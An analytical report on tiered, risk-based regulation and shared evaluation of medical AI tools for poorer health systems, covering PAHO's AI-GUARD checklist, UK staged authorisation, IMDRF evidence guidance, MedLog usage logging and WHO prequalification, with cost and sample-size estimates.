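At least nine countries review every medical device before sale, including those that pose little risk. Steuerwald and colleagues list Kenya, Tanzania, Nigeria, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates, Jordan and Serbia. WHO does not recommend this review for lower-risk products, and its model framework for device law ties the assessment before sale to the product's risk class (WHO, 2023). Matching review to risk matters most to a regulator with few staff to spare for riskier software.

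Tiered assurance means stricter requirements for riskier tools and uses. Device classes already work roughly this way, but they depend mainly on what the maker says the product is for. Under newer proposals, requirements also depend on who uses the tool, whether anyone would catch its mistakes, and how closely staff monitor it after release.

### How AI-GUARD sorts tools

The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) and the Inter-American Development Bank published the most detailed of these schemes in June 2026. PAHO's *AI-GUARD Tool* (2026) is a set of checklists for ministries, hospitals and health programmes that want to buy, build or expand an AI tool. It is advisory and doesn't replace a regulator's approval. The institution that will use the AI tool fills in the checklists, not the tool's maker.

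Staff begin with seven questions, each scored from 1 to 4. Two measure risk. One is how far the tool affects decisions, from no direct effect on care (1) to directly influencing diagnosis or eligibility (4). The other is whom it affects, from internal staff (1) to vulnerable or underserved people (4). The rest cover the tool's purpose, the reason for using AI, the type of project, the evidence and who is accountable. Staff average the scores for value, risk and readiness, and use the results to choose a tier.

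| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical tools | Drafting, translation, office automation | Clinical decision support, risk scores, public-facing apps | Diagnostic AI, resource allocation, national outbreak detection |
| Items on the checklist | 18 | 25 | 29 |
| Minimum score for public health value | 50 of 100 | 60 | 70 |
| Minimum score for readiness | 60 | 65 | 70 |
| Minimum score for bias safeguards | None | 60 | 70 |
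| Assessment expires after | 24 months | 18 months | 12 months |

Some features put a tool in Tier 3 regardless of its average, including replacing human decisions, operating nationally, and affecting vulnerable or underserved populations. Staff who are unsure must choose the higher tier, and PAHO tells institutions not to downgrade a tool manually.

The trigger for underserved populations is a problem for poor countries. A rural clinic in Malawi serves hardly anyone else, so almost any tool that touches its patients would land in Tier 3. Caution is reasonable because these patients are unlikely to get a second opinion. But if nearly everything is in the top tier, a ministry can no longer use the scheme to choose where to concentrate its few experts. A ministry that adopts AI-GUARD should probably count vulnerability towards the risk score but not assign a tier on that basis alone.

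The examples overlap too. Clinical decision support is in Tier 2 and AI-assisted diagnosis is in Tier 3, but AI Consult arguably does both. The opening scores can also be misread, because a high number usually indicates concern. For example, a project with no defined objective gets a 4 towards "strategic value". PAHO warns against applying the averages mechanically.

### What each tier demands

For Tier 1, an institution names someone responsible, writes rules for using the tool, and has a person check its output. Staff mustn't put identifiable patient data into public AI tools.

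Tier 2 adds documents on the training data and on accuracy for different patient groups, a way for clinicians to override the tool, and a log of overrides. The institution must also plan how to detect drift and show who will pay the running costs for 24 months. Tier 3 adds an oversight committee, a legal review, formal measures of fairness, an emergency shutdown, and a contract that allows independent evaluation.

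Each item earns two points for yes, one for partial and none for no. Five omissions lead to automatic rejection, because good paperwork could otherwise make up for a dangerous gap. A Tier 3 tool fails if it has no independent validation, no results for patient subgroups or no monitoring plan. A Tier 2 or Tier 3 tool also fails if nobody can override it or no senior person is responsible for it. The guidance is inconsistent about independent validation, which it elsewhere only "strongly" recommends for Tier 3.

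The institution mostly checks its own work in the lower tiers. In Tier 3, the reviewers can't include the project's leader or main developers, and they must declare conflicts of interest. A university, a regulator or another health agency may carry out an external review.

In Tier 2, a major model update, a new group of patients or reports of harm requires a new assessment before the old one expires. In Tier 3, any update to the underlying model does. This could be a heavy burden for a clinic that uses a hosted language model, which gives open models with fixed weights another advantage. But an institution that deploys an open model takes on all the documentation and testing that AI-GUARD otherwise assigns to vendors, even if it hasn't changed the model.

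PAHO gives the example of a hospital that wants AI to help rank emergency patients. The hospital scores 75 for governance, 75 for human control and 37.5 for evidence. The average, 62.5, is below the Tier 2 minimum of 65, and the score for bias safeguards, 50, is below the minimum of 60. The hospital therefore gets a "temporary conditional authorization", but it must still fix the gaps within 90 days, before full deployment. That is enough time to write a training plan but probably not to get outside validation, since the Kenyan trial needed twelve weeks just to enrol its patients.

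### Three tools in one scheme

PAHO estimates that filling in the checklist takes 5 to 7 minutes in Tier 1 and 25 to 35 in Tier 3. Producing the evidence takes much longer, as three hypothetical tools show.

The appointment assistant suggests free slots and drafts reminders for a clerk to check. The decision aid comments on a clinical officer's notes, and the officer may ignore the comments. The triage system decides by itself who can wait and who should go to hospital. AI-GUARD doesn't set sample sizes, so the evidence and staff time below are illustrative. The costs are based on $100 per day of staff time and the $9.17 per assessment that Rwandan doctors earned.

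| | Appointment assistant | Decision aid | Triage system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier | 1 | 2 (3 in most rural clinics) | 3 |
| Main documents | Person responsible, rules of use, supplier's terms | Known limits, contract on updates, override log, drift plan, two-year budget | The same, plus oversight committee, legal review and shutdown plan |
| Evidence | A month of checking for errors | 1,500 graded answers, broken down by patient group | Silent test on about 10,000 patients |
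| Staff time | 5 days | 60 days | 200 days |
| Rough initial cost | $500 | $20,000 | $206,000 |

The triage system needs so many patients because emergencies are rare. Suppose it catches 95 percent of them, and the ministry wants to know that figure to within three percentage points. The number of emergencies needed is

1.96² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.03² ≈ 203

If one patient in 50 is an emergency, the test has to include about 10,150 patients. Having two doctors judge each case costs $186,000 in total. As in PATH's silent trial, staff wouldn't see the system's decisions.

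Testing subgroups could cost far more. If a tenth of the patients speak a minority language, the test would include only about 20 emergencies among them, and the margin of error for that group would be roughly ten percentage points. To measure accuracy for them as precisely as for everyone else, the ministry would need about 10,000 patients who speak that language.

Even if the triage system gets good results, AI-GUARD requires a person to approve each decision in Tier 3 unless a legal and ethical review accepts a documented reason for doing without one. Someone must still be able to shut the system down, and the clinic needs a plan for returning to manual triage.

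A rural clinic would pay more for the decision aid than the table suggests, because using the tool with its patients would place it in Tier 3. If an outside team repeated the grading and the extra paperwork took another 60 days, the cost would double to about $40,000. It would recur every year if the full assessment had to be redone. Spread over a year's visits, $40,000 is 11 cents a visit for a network as busy as Penda's, but $1.67 for a district with 2,000 visits a month, which is about 40 times AI Consult's model fee.

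The appointment assistant would also move straight to Tier 3 if it began to rank patients for scarce slots, because it would then influence the allocation of public resources. Its maker might regard the ranking as a small new feature.

### Weighing added risk against impact

AI-GUARD scores a tool's public health value separately from its risk. The Tony Blair Institute plots impact and risk on one chart and measures both against current practice. Its risk score combines how likely harm is, how severe it would be, and how likely someone is to notice the problem in time. Impact covers patients' health, productivity and access to care. The size of each bubble shows how ready the technology is for routine use.

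The Institute favours rolling out high-impact, low-risk tools and using low-impact, low-risk ones as test cases or for modest savings. High-impact, high-risk tools need more careful governance, but the Institute doesn't want governments to leave them until last.

The chart could help a health minister decide which tools to look at, but it wouldn't help much with deciding whether to approve one. The Institute describes the placements as illustrative and qualitative, and doesn't specify what evidence a tool needs in each part of the chart or who should settle disputes about where a tool belongs.

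Under its definitions, moving a tool from a teaching hospital to a village clinic raises the potential impact, because current care is worse. It may also raise the risk, because there is no specialist to notice a mistake. Scarcity is therefore a reason to test a tool sooner, but it doesn't justify putting the tool in a lower tier.

### Learner plates for new models

Britain may let some AI tools into use before the evidence for them is complete. In 2025, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's device regulator, set up an independent commission on AI in healthcare, chaired by Alastair Denniston, a co-author of the Kenyan trial. According to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the commission recommended "staged authorisations" on 10 September. Clinicians would first use a new model under close supervision and within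 tight limits. Its maker would get fuller authorisation if the model proved safe and effective in practice.

The commission also wants continuous monitoring throughout a device's life, public access to safety information and stronger enforcement powers. The government has yet to respond formally to these recommendations, and it will have to deal with divided opinion. In the commission's call for evidence, 65 percent of respondents from industry thought the current rules at least somewhat restrictive, while 77 percent of those from the public thought them at least somewhat loose, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post market surveillance, innovation* (2026).

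A supervised first stage would suit a tool like AI Consult, whose value depends on whether clinicians follow its advice. But the first users would probably be well-equipped hospitals. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes partnerships with healthcare providers that can show they are ready for AI. A poor country that copied this would learn how a tool performs in its best hospital, which only roughly indicates how it would perform in a district clinic. It would do better to have donors equip a few ordinary clinics for the first stage.

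The commission wants contracts to divide responsibility between the maker and the healthcare provider, so that frontline staff don't bear all of it. It also recommends a "readiness toolbox" to help providers judge whether they can use a product safely. Jennifer Dixon, who runs the commission's research partner, the Health Foundation, said the real test would be whether Britain's health service had the capacity and skills to monitor AI. Most poorer health systems have less capacity and fewer skills for this monitoring.

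### Choosing the kind of evidence

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) has drafted a more technical account of how evidence can vary with risk, the *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026). In March 2026, the forum agreed to release the draft for 90 days of public consultation (IMDRF, 2026). National regulators may build on the framework, but a maker can't use it to demand approval because it is neither regulation nor guidance.

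The draft lists studies of stored data, simulations, silent tests and studies that follow new patients, and the choice among them depends on the tool's intended use and risk. To judge whether the tool performs well enough, its maker should consider how serious the illness is, whether a later step would catch a mistake, and whether the output leads to action without a clinician. A tuberculosis program whose results go on to a laboratory test can therefore tolerate more false alarms than one whose results lead directly to treatment.

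For tools that advise clinicians, IMDRF wants makers to consider studies of the clinician and the software working together. It also recommends asking at the start whether AI is needed, since a simpler rules-based program might be enough. Penda's non-AI reminders are an example of such a program.

Checks at installation can also vary with the risk. For a simple tool, testing it on a site's old records may be enough. A tool that fits into a complicated workflow may need a supervised trial period. The draft also suggests releasing a tool to a few sites at a time.

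### Less proof before release, more watching after it

All these schemes allow some evidence to come after release, at least for some tools. This makes sense if staff would find a bad tool quickly. Using the figures from the earlier illustration, finding a bad tool after three months instead of twelve would save an expected $540,000 in a network with 100,000 visits a month, and $10,800 in a district with 2,000.

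Monitoring doesn't get cheaper in the same proportion. Suppose 4 percent of a tool's answers are unsafe at release, and a doctor grades 100 random answers a month. After three months, the sample would usually be large enough to reveal a rise to 8 percent. The grading costs about $11,000 a year at the Rwandan rate, and the district needs about as large a sample as the network. The network should clearly pay for it, but the district would spend as much in one year as it could expect to save.

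Monitoring is therefore largely another fixed cost, and delaying work until after release can shift its cost from the maker to the clinic. IMDRF notes that makers are legally responsible for monitoring but may depend on the places using their devices for much of the data. A regulator that relaxes testing in exchange for monitoring should settle who will collect the data and who will pay them.

### A record of every use

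Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, propose a common format called MedLog that creates a record every time someone uses a medical model. Korom and Mateen, who worked on the Kenyan studies, are among the co-authors. Each record has nine fields:

- a header with the time and system details
- the model and its version
- the user
- the patient or other subject
- the inputs
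- the model's intermediate steps
- the output
- what happened afterwards
- the user's feedback

A pilot in an intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland, found a fault in software that estimates patients' risk of organ failure every five minutes. Staff couldn't see the fault at the bedside. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the average estimate was 18 percent when their last blood test was under two hours old, but 1 percent when it was over 22 hours old. The software seemed to treat the lack of a recent test as a sign that doctors weren't worried. Earlier testing had found only a small effect because it excluded periods when measurements were missing. In a hospital that seldom runs blood tests, a model with this fault could often give false reassurance.

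Logging also exposed problems with a far less dangerous tool. In New York, Noori and colleagues recorded 2.9 million predictions of whether patients would miss appointments. The model predicted that 32 percent of patients with evening appointments would miss them, but 59 percent did. It was also less accurate during severe weather. If a clinic used such predictions to double-book patients, these errors could leave some waiting for hours or without a slot. AI-GUARD's Tier 1 checklist doesn't require accuracy for different groups, so the problem could go undetected.

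A third pilot shows that the equipment can be modest. At a hospital in Ho Chi Minh City, Vietnam, a laptop with 16 GB of memory ran a model that monitored 15 tetanus patients through a sensor. The log showed that alerts stayed frequent while patients were recovering, possibly because the model's training data included few recovering patients. But the pilot also needed a study clinician to assess alerts, and clinicians with enough time for this are harder to find than the equipment.

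Health systems can limit storage costs by logging everything during a pilot or after an update, then keeping detailed records of only a sample. Logs are useful only if someone reviews them and has the authority to switch off the tool. AI-GUARD suggests responding to minor errors within five working days, to systematic errors within 48 hours, and to serious harm immediately.

### Makers who aim for a lower tier

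A maker can avoid scrutiny through how it describes its product. According to HTN, the UK commission found that makers declare many AI products Class I, the lowest class, and that some of these may need more oversight than self-registration before use. British guidance also leaves voice software outside device law if it only transcribes, summarises or suggests clinical codes for a clinician to review, so a maker might be tempted to present a diagnosis as a "suggested code".

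This complicates WHO's advice to leave lower-risk products unreviewed, which works only if those products really are low-risk. Instead of reviewing every product, a regulator could inspect a random sample of self-declared ones and fine makers who misclassify them. The commission recommends fines for makers who break the rules.

It also helps to let the buyer choose the tier based on what staff will do with the tool, as AI-GUARD does. The buyer may also want to avoid paperwork, so somebody else should check its choice. Usage logs could later provide evidence of how staff use the tool. If clinicians accept its "suggestions" almost every time, even the wrong ones, the regulator should treat the tool as making the decision.

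### Advice with no senior clinician present

Most tiered schemes treat a tool as safer if a person can reject its output. This protection is weak when that person is a clinical officer who works alone and doesn't know the answer. IMDRF lists problems including automation bias (trusting a machine over one's own judgement), fatigue from checking the tool's output, and gradual loss of clinical knowledge. It warns that these may develop over time and not show up in testing or early use.

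Officers in the Kenyan trial rarely followed AI Consult's red alerts in full, so they were not obeying it blindly. But because most of the advice was good, this is weak evidence that they would recognise bad advice, or that they would still be as sceptical after two years.

The fact that users can ignore a tool should therefore lower its tier only if the maker has shown that they can spot its mistakes. The maker could test this by giving clinical officers written cases that include some deliberately wrong advice and counting how often they accept it. With 50 officers and 20 cases each, this would take a few days. The study should use the officers who will work with the tool, because specialists would probably catch more errors. If the officers accept most of the wrong advice, the regulator should classify the tool as though it acted alone.

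### Clinics that keep paper records

In a clinic with paper records, nobody can easily link the software's advice to what happened to the patient. Noori and colleagues propose a minimal version of MedLog for such places. It logs only the header, the model version and the output, and a phone can store the entries until it has a connection. Staff can link the entries to the time and place of a visit instead of an electronic patient record.

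With this, a ministry could see which version gave which advice and more easily trace patients after a fault is found. This wouldn't show whether the advice was right. Researchers found the faults in Bern and New York because they could compare predictions with what happened.

A ministry could fill some of the gap by paying staff at a few typical clinics to phone patients after their visits. If each of five clinics followed up 200 patients a month, the ministry would have 12,000 outcomes after a year. It could then detect a large increase in treatment failures, but it could still miss a small increase or a rare harm.

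If a health system can't manage even this, it shouldn't accept a promise of monitoring in place of testing. An appointment assistant can still go ahead, because patients and clerks will notice most of its mistakes. But if a triage system working alone misses an emergency, the patient may never come back and nobody may notice the mistake, so the evidence has to come before release.

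## Sharing evaluation between countries

A health ministry that can't monitor a triage system has to test it before release, which cost about $206,000 in the earlier example. Ten ministries that each tested the same product would spend over $2 million. They could instead split the cost of one full assessment and each run a smaller check on their own patients.

Let F be the cost of a full assessment, b the cost of a local check and N the number of countries. Acting alone, the countries spend NF in total. Acting together, they spend F + Nb, which is less whenever

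b < F(N − 1)/N

The table shows the total bill if a full assessment costs $200,000.

| | 2 countries | 10 countries | 50 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each country acts alone | $400,000 | $2 million | $10 million |
| Shared, local check costs $20,000 | $240,000 | $400,000 | $1.2 million |
| Shared, local check costs $100,000 | $400,000 | $1.2 million | $5.2 million |
| Shared, local check costs $180,000 | $560,000 | $2 million | $9.2 million |
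| Shared, local check costs $200,000 | $600,000 | $2.2 million | $10.2 million |

If each country's local check costs $20,000, ten countries sharing an assessment each save 80 percent compared with acting alone. Adding another forty countries lowers the cost per country only from $40,000 to $24,000, because each still pays for its own check. If the local check costs as much as the full assessment, sharing is worse than acting alone, because each country also pays its share of the joint assessment.

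### How much each country has to repeat

The size of b depends on how much a tool's accuracy varies from place to place. Suppose a triage tool catches 90 percent of emergencies on average, and a ministry wants to know the figure for its own country to within three percentage points. With no outside evidence, it needs about 384 emergencies. If other countries have already established the average, it needs roughly

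n = p(1 − p)(1/s² − 1/τ²)

Here p is the average accuracy, s is the precision the ministry wants (three points divided by 1.96), and τ is the standard deviation of accuracy between countries. If τ is two points, about two-thirds of countries are within two points of the average.

| Spread between countries (τ) | Local emergencies needed | Share of a full test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | None | 0% |
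| 2 points | 159 | 41% |
| 3 points | 284 | 74% |
| 5 points | 348 | 91% |

Even a modest spread therefore removes most of the saving on accuracy tests. The formula may also overstate the saving, because it assumes that the new country resembles those already studied. A ministry can save more by accepting a wider margin of error. With a margin of six points and a spread of three, it would need no local testing.

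Some parts of an assessment hardly vary between countries, and sharing is most valuable for these. One team can review the software's design, security and training data, and the maker's quality management system, for every country. Nobody knows how much a new tool's performance varies between countries until several have tested the same version in the same way, so the first few countries should run full tests and publish the results.

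### The precedent of medicines and vaccines

Countries have shared assessments of other health products for decades through WHO prequalification. The programme had listed more than 1,700 products by the end of 2025, according to *Prequalification of health products* (WHO, 2026). Donors use the list to buy billions of dollars' worth of products a year, nearly half of it vaccines. An independent evaluation cited by Steuerwald and colleagues found that WHO had given 300 to 400 million people access to medical products. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the programme also listed 11 vaccines and 42 diagnostic tests for emergency use.

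Medicines suit this arrangement because countries can share the hard part of checking them. A buyer needs to know that the drug works and that the factory makes it properly. WHO can read the trial data and inspect the factory once, and its findings hold nearly everywhere, so b is small in the notation above.

Software has no production line to inspect, but its accuracy varies from clinic to clinic. Mateen and colleagues accept that drugs also vary in how well they work from person to person, though much less than AI tools do. They conclude that passing WHO's required accuracy study "isn't even a useful litmus test" for an AI tool. That goes too far, because a program that does badly on X-rays from two regions is unlikely to do well in a third. A shared study can at least eliminate weak products, though it can't show that a product that does well in the study will do well elsewhere.

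Diagnostic tests are a closer comparison to AI than pills are, and WHO has been slow to prequalify them. The process takes two to three years on average, and several people told Steuerwald and colleagues that it can take much longer.

### Reliance in practice

A regulator can rely on another regulator's review without a treaty or joint committee. Australia, Singapore and Thailand have done this with medical devices for some time and report faster reviews. WHO also does this, and used the review by Singapore's regulator when it prequalified a tuberculosis test for the first time in 2024, according to MLO's *WHO announces first prequalification of a tuberculosis diagnostic test* (2024).

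In July, WHO (2026) published an interim list of 12 device regulators, which includes those of the United States, the EU, Brazil, China and Singapore, but none in Africa. WHO compiled the list from regulators it already recognised and from the management committee of the IMDRF, the device regulators' forum. It hasn't yet given them the full performance evaluation it plans for permanent members, so a place on the list isn't evidence that a regulator is good at judging AI.

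Reliance also saves less if the second reviewer repeats the work. Manufacturers told Steuerwald and colleagues that WHO's shorter route for products approved elsewhere hadn't made prequalification much faster. WHO inspected two of one company's factories even though both had passed an audit that several strict regulators accept. These are complaints from industry, and in January 2026 WHO introduced a procedure for diagnostic tests that relies more on other regulators' work.

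Joint registration is the next step after prequalification. According to WHO's *Collaborative Registration Procedure for medical products*, WHO gives participating regulators its full assessment report, and each uses it to reach its own decision, ideally within 90 working days. Prat (2026) reports in *World Health Organization Update* that 41 regulators have joined the procedure for diagnostic tests and that they completed 41 registrations in 2025, with a median time of 71 days.

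The procedure is fast, but few products have benefited. According to another WHO update, it has led to 105 registrations since it began in 2019, fewer than three per participating regulator. The 71 days start only after prequalification, so a maker may wait three years for WHO to prequalify a product and then another ten weeks for the country to register it. WHO is extending the procedure to devices that mature regulators have assessed, which would let some makers skip the wait for prequalification.

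### The African Medicines Agency

African countries are also building a shared institution, the African Medicines Agency. This African Union body, based in Kigali, has been operating since October 2025, according to allAfrica's *L'Agence africaine du médicament franchit une nouvelle étape* (2026). A year later, 34 of the Union's 55 members had ratified the agency's treaty, according to allAfrica's *African Countries Must Act On the Call to Ratify the Ama Treaty* (2026).

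In October 2026 the agency launched seven expert committees, including one for medical devices, diagnostics and emerging technologies, which would presumably handle AI. allAfrica's *African Medicines Agency Names Expert Committees to Strengthen Drug Regulation* (2026) reports that the committees will assess evidence and write recommendations, while each country will still make its own decisions. As a regional precedent, it cites the East African Community, where the median time for a joint assessment of medicines fell from 553 days in 2015 to 259 in 2023.

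A common dossier could change which markets are worth entering. In the earlier example, a maker skipped ten countries with 200,000 visits each because it needed 300,000 visits per country to recover the €30,000 cost of registration. If a shared assessment cut that cost to €10,000, the maker would need only 100,000 visits per country and would enter all ten.

The agency's director general, Delese Mimi Darko, also wants manufacturers to seek advice much earlier. In The New Times' *Building Africa's Pharmaceutical Future Starts With Regulation* (2026), she describes a hub where they can ask what evidence regulators will expect before they pay to collect it. Manufacturers in continental pilot programmes have often had to rework a submission several times to complete it. The advice isn't binding, so a national regulator could still ask for something else.

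AI will have to compete with the agency's other priorities, which include fighting falsified medicines and helping Africa manufacture more of its own drugs. For devices, the African Union's older harmonisation programme has started with diagnostic tests. *The African Continental Listing Procedure of in-vitro diagnostics (IVDs)* (Moeti, 2025) describes a continental list that grew out of an emergency list for mpox tests.

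### HealthAI's network and shared warnings

HealthAI, a Geneva non-profit, runs a Global Regulatory Network that helps governments build expertise and agree on standards but doesn't approve products. The network had ten signatory countries by about May 2025, according to Devex. Leal and colleagues write that HealthAI is working on a public directory of registered AI tools and an early-warning system for harm, and they urge regulators to recognise each other's approvals.

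The warning system could be the more valuable of the two, because it lets countries share monitoring as well as testing. Suppose ten countries use the same faulty version and each has a 10 percent chance of noticing the fault in any month. A country on its own would take ten months on average to notice it. If all ten share what they find, the chance that at least one notices in a given month is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent, and the average wait falls to about a month and a half. This works only for faults that affect every country. If the problem is with one district's X-ray machines, someone in that district would still have to spot it.

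### Opening the door at WHO

In December 2025, Mateen and colleagues proposed two ways to change prequalification for AI. Under the modest proposal, WHO would keep checking makers against international standards for quality systems, software and AI management, so that each country wouldn't have to. WHO would also borrow two rules from its other programmes.

Makers of products that control disease-carrying insects, such as bed nets and sprays, can ask WHO which evaluation route to take, whereas makers of AI tools have to wait until WHO invites their kind of product. Letting AI developers approach WHO in the same way would help, for instance, the developer of a cervical screening device, who currently has no way to apply.

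The other comes from vaccines. WHO accepts a vaccine only if the country that produces it has a working regulator. For AI, Mateen and colleagues would apply the condition to the country using the tool instead. WHO's approval would count there only if the country's own regulator can monitor the tool after release. WHO would add the minimum requirements to its grading tool for device regulators.

This addresses drift directly, but it could exclude the countries that need prequalification most. If WHO required level 3, no country in sub-Saharan Africa would have qualified when Mateen and colleagues wrote. Donors might then refuse to pay for the tool there. A lower requirement makes more sense, such as a named official who receives reports of harm and can order clinics to stop using the tool. The African Medicines Agency could perhaps do some of the monitoring for countries that can't meet even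 this requirement.

### A certificate for each model version

The larger proposal would move WHO away from routine checks and towards something that few national regulators can do. It concerns foundation models, the large general models on which other developers build medical tools. The process would go roughly like this:

1. The model's developer gives WHO a confidential file on its design, training data and development.
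2. WHO audits the file, checks the developer's performance claims and possibly tries to make the model fail.
3. At least one country tests the model locally and reports success.
4. WHO issues a digital certificate tied to that version, for example through its hash.
5. Any other country confirms that it has the certified version, then runs only a bridging study, a smaller test of whether the results hold for its own patients.

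Both parts of the idea have precedents. Vaccine makers already give regulators around the world secret details of adjuvants, ingredients that strengthen the immune response. WHO runs a network that lets countries verify each other's health documents, such as COVID-19 vaccination certificates.

Sharing evaluation is attractive mainly because many tools rely on the same few models. If 20 tools used the same model and each needed approval in ten countries, one audit of the model would support 200 approvals. An auditor with access to the training data could also check whether it contained the questions in a published medical test, which outsiders can't easily do.

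Persuading developers to take part would be difficult. OpenAI has little commercial reason to certify a free model or open its files on one, and a group like HelpMum couldn't supply Meta's files. The hash is also less useful for closed models, because clinics can't check their weights.

An audit would also leave the most important local questions unanswered, such as whether a model gives safe advice in Hausa. The Hausa study tested this cheaply, without access to any developer's files. If money is short, bridging studies should be funded before audits.

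Mateen and colleagues prefer the larger reform partly because they want regional bodies, such as the African Medicines Agency, to take over the standard checks. Darko, a co-author, runs that agency. Their reasoning is still sensible, since an African institution with its own reviewers may outlast a donor-funded project in Geneva. But the agency had been operating for only two months when they published, so WHO would be unwise to drop the standard checks before another body can do them.

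### When the approved version is out of date

A maker that updates its software every three months would release eight to twelve new versions during a two- to three-year review. Joint registration adds to this problem because it covers only the version that WHO approved.

Agreed change plans can also conflict with WHO's listing. Suppose Ghana allows a maker to recalibrate its program whenever accuracy falls. After a year, Ghana's version may work better for Ghanaian patients but no longer match the one WHO listed. Mateen and colleagues worry that regulators would avoid such plans to keep the listing valid.

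WHO could approve the change plan together with the product and require each new version to pass a fixed set of cases that developers haven't seen. Grading 1,500 answers for each of four updates a year would cost about $55,000 at the Rwandan doctors' rate. That is a lot for one country, but ten countries sharing the cost would pay only $5,500 each. WHO would also need to act when a version fails. WHO's *Screening and Triage of TB using Computer Aided Detection Software* already provides for audits after listing and for removing products that stop complying.

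### One gate for everybody

A shared evaluation could exclude small makers more thoroughly than ten national ones, because a firm that fails it loses every market at once. Manufacturers in low- and middle-income countries produce more than 40 percent of prequalified medicines and half of prequalified vaccines, but most of the companies with prequalified HIV tests come from rich countries. Prequalification therefore doesn't have to exclude poorer countries' industries, though a vaccine manufacturer is usually a much bigger business than an AI start-up.

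It would help if products could qualify in more than one way. Steuerwald and colleagues want countries to let aid programmes buy any product that either WHO or a strict regulator has approved. Donors could also help new African firms by accepting products that the African Medicines Agency has assessed, once the agency has shown that its reviews are sound.

WHO also has limited money and staff. It names sustained funding as one of prequalification's main challenges, and Mateen and colleagues say resources for global development are at "historic lows". WHO used to publish each product's progress through the process but has stopped. Steuerwald and colleagues point out that this makes it harder to show that the programme needs more money. Audits of foundation models would strain the budget further, because WHO would have to compete with AI companies for staff.

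### Approving without checking

A regulator with three staff may accept the shared assessment and skip the local check. Skipping it is usually a small risk for a pill but a larger one for an AI tool, because the local check covers what the shared assessment can't. WHO publishes a list of device regulators, but it leaves responsibility with whoever relies on them and accepts no liability for the result. Any mistake in the shared assessment would also spread to every country that copied it.

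Certificates should state which populations, languages and equipment evaluators tested the tool with, so that a Zambian official can see whether anyone has tried it in Bemba. Donors could also withhold payment for a tool until the country publishes its local results.

Even careful ministries have a reason to delay testing a tool, because the first country to test it bears most of the cost and the risk of failure, while later ones can run a cheaper check. If every ministry waits for another to go first, the tool never gets tested. A donor could solve this by paying for full tests in three or four countries chosen for their differences, which would also show how much the tool's accuracy varies between countries.

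### Who would pay

Suppose ten countries together assess five tools a year, at $200,000 for each shared assessment and $20,000 for each country's local check of a tool. They would spend $2 million a year, compared with $10 million if each country assessed all five tools itself. The $60 million that donors have set aside to evaluate AI tools would fund the shared assessments and local checks for 30 years, although the donors intend it for other studies.

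Charging makers the full $200,000 in advance would recreate the problem that sharing is meant to solve. A levy on use would be fairer to small firms. At one cent a visit, the levy would recover the cost of assessing a tool after 20 million visits, and a network the size of Penda's would pay about $3,650 a year. If half the assessed tools never sold, the levy on those that did would have to double to cover the assessments of the rest.

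A levy can't easily pay for testing an open model that clinics download for free, so governments or donors would have to fund it. Ministries should pay for at least part of their local checks, or the checks may stop when the donor leaves.

Donors also have a conflict of interest when they fund both the tools and the evaluations, as the Gates Foundation does. They could reduce it by giving the shared evaluator several years of funding in advance and letting it decide which results to publish.
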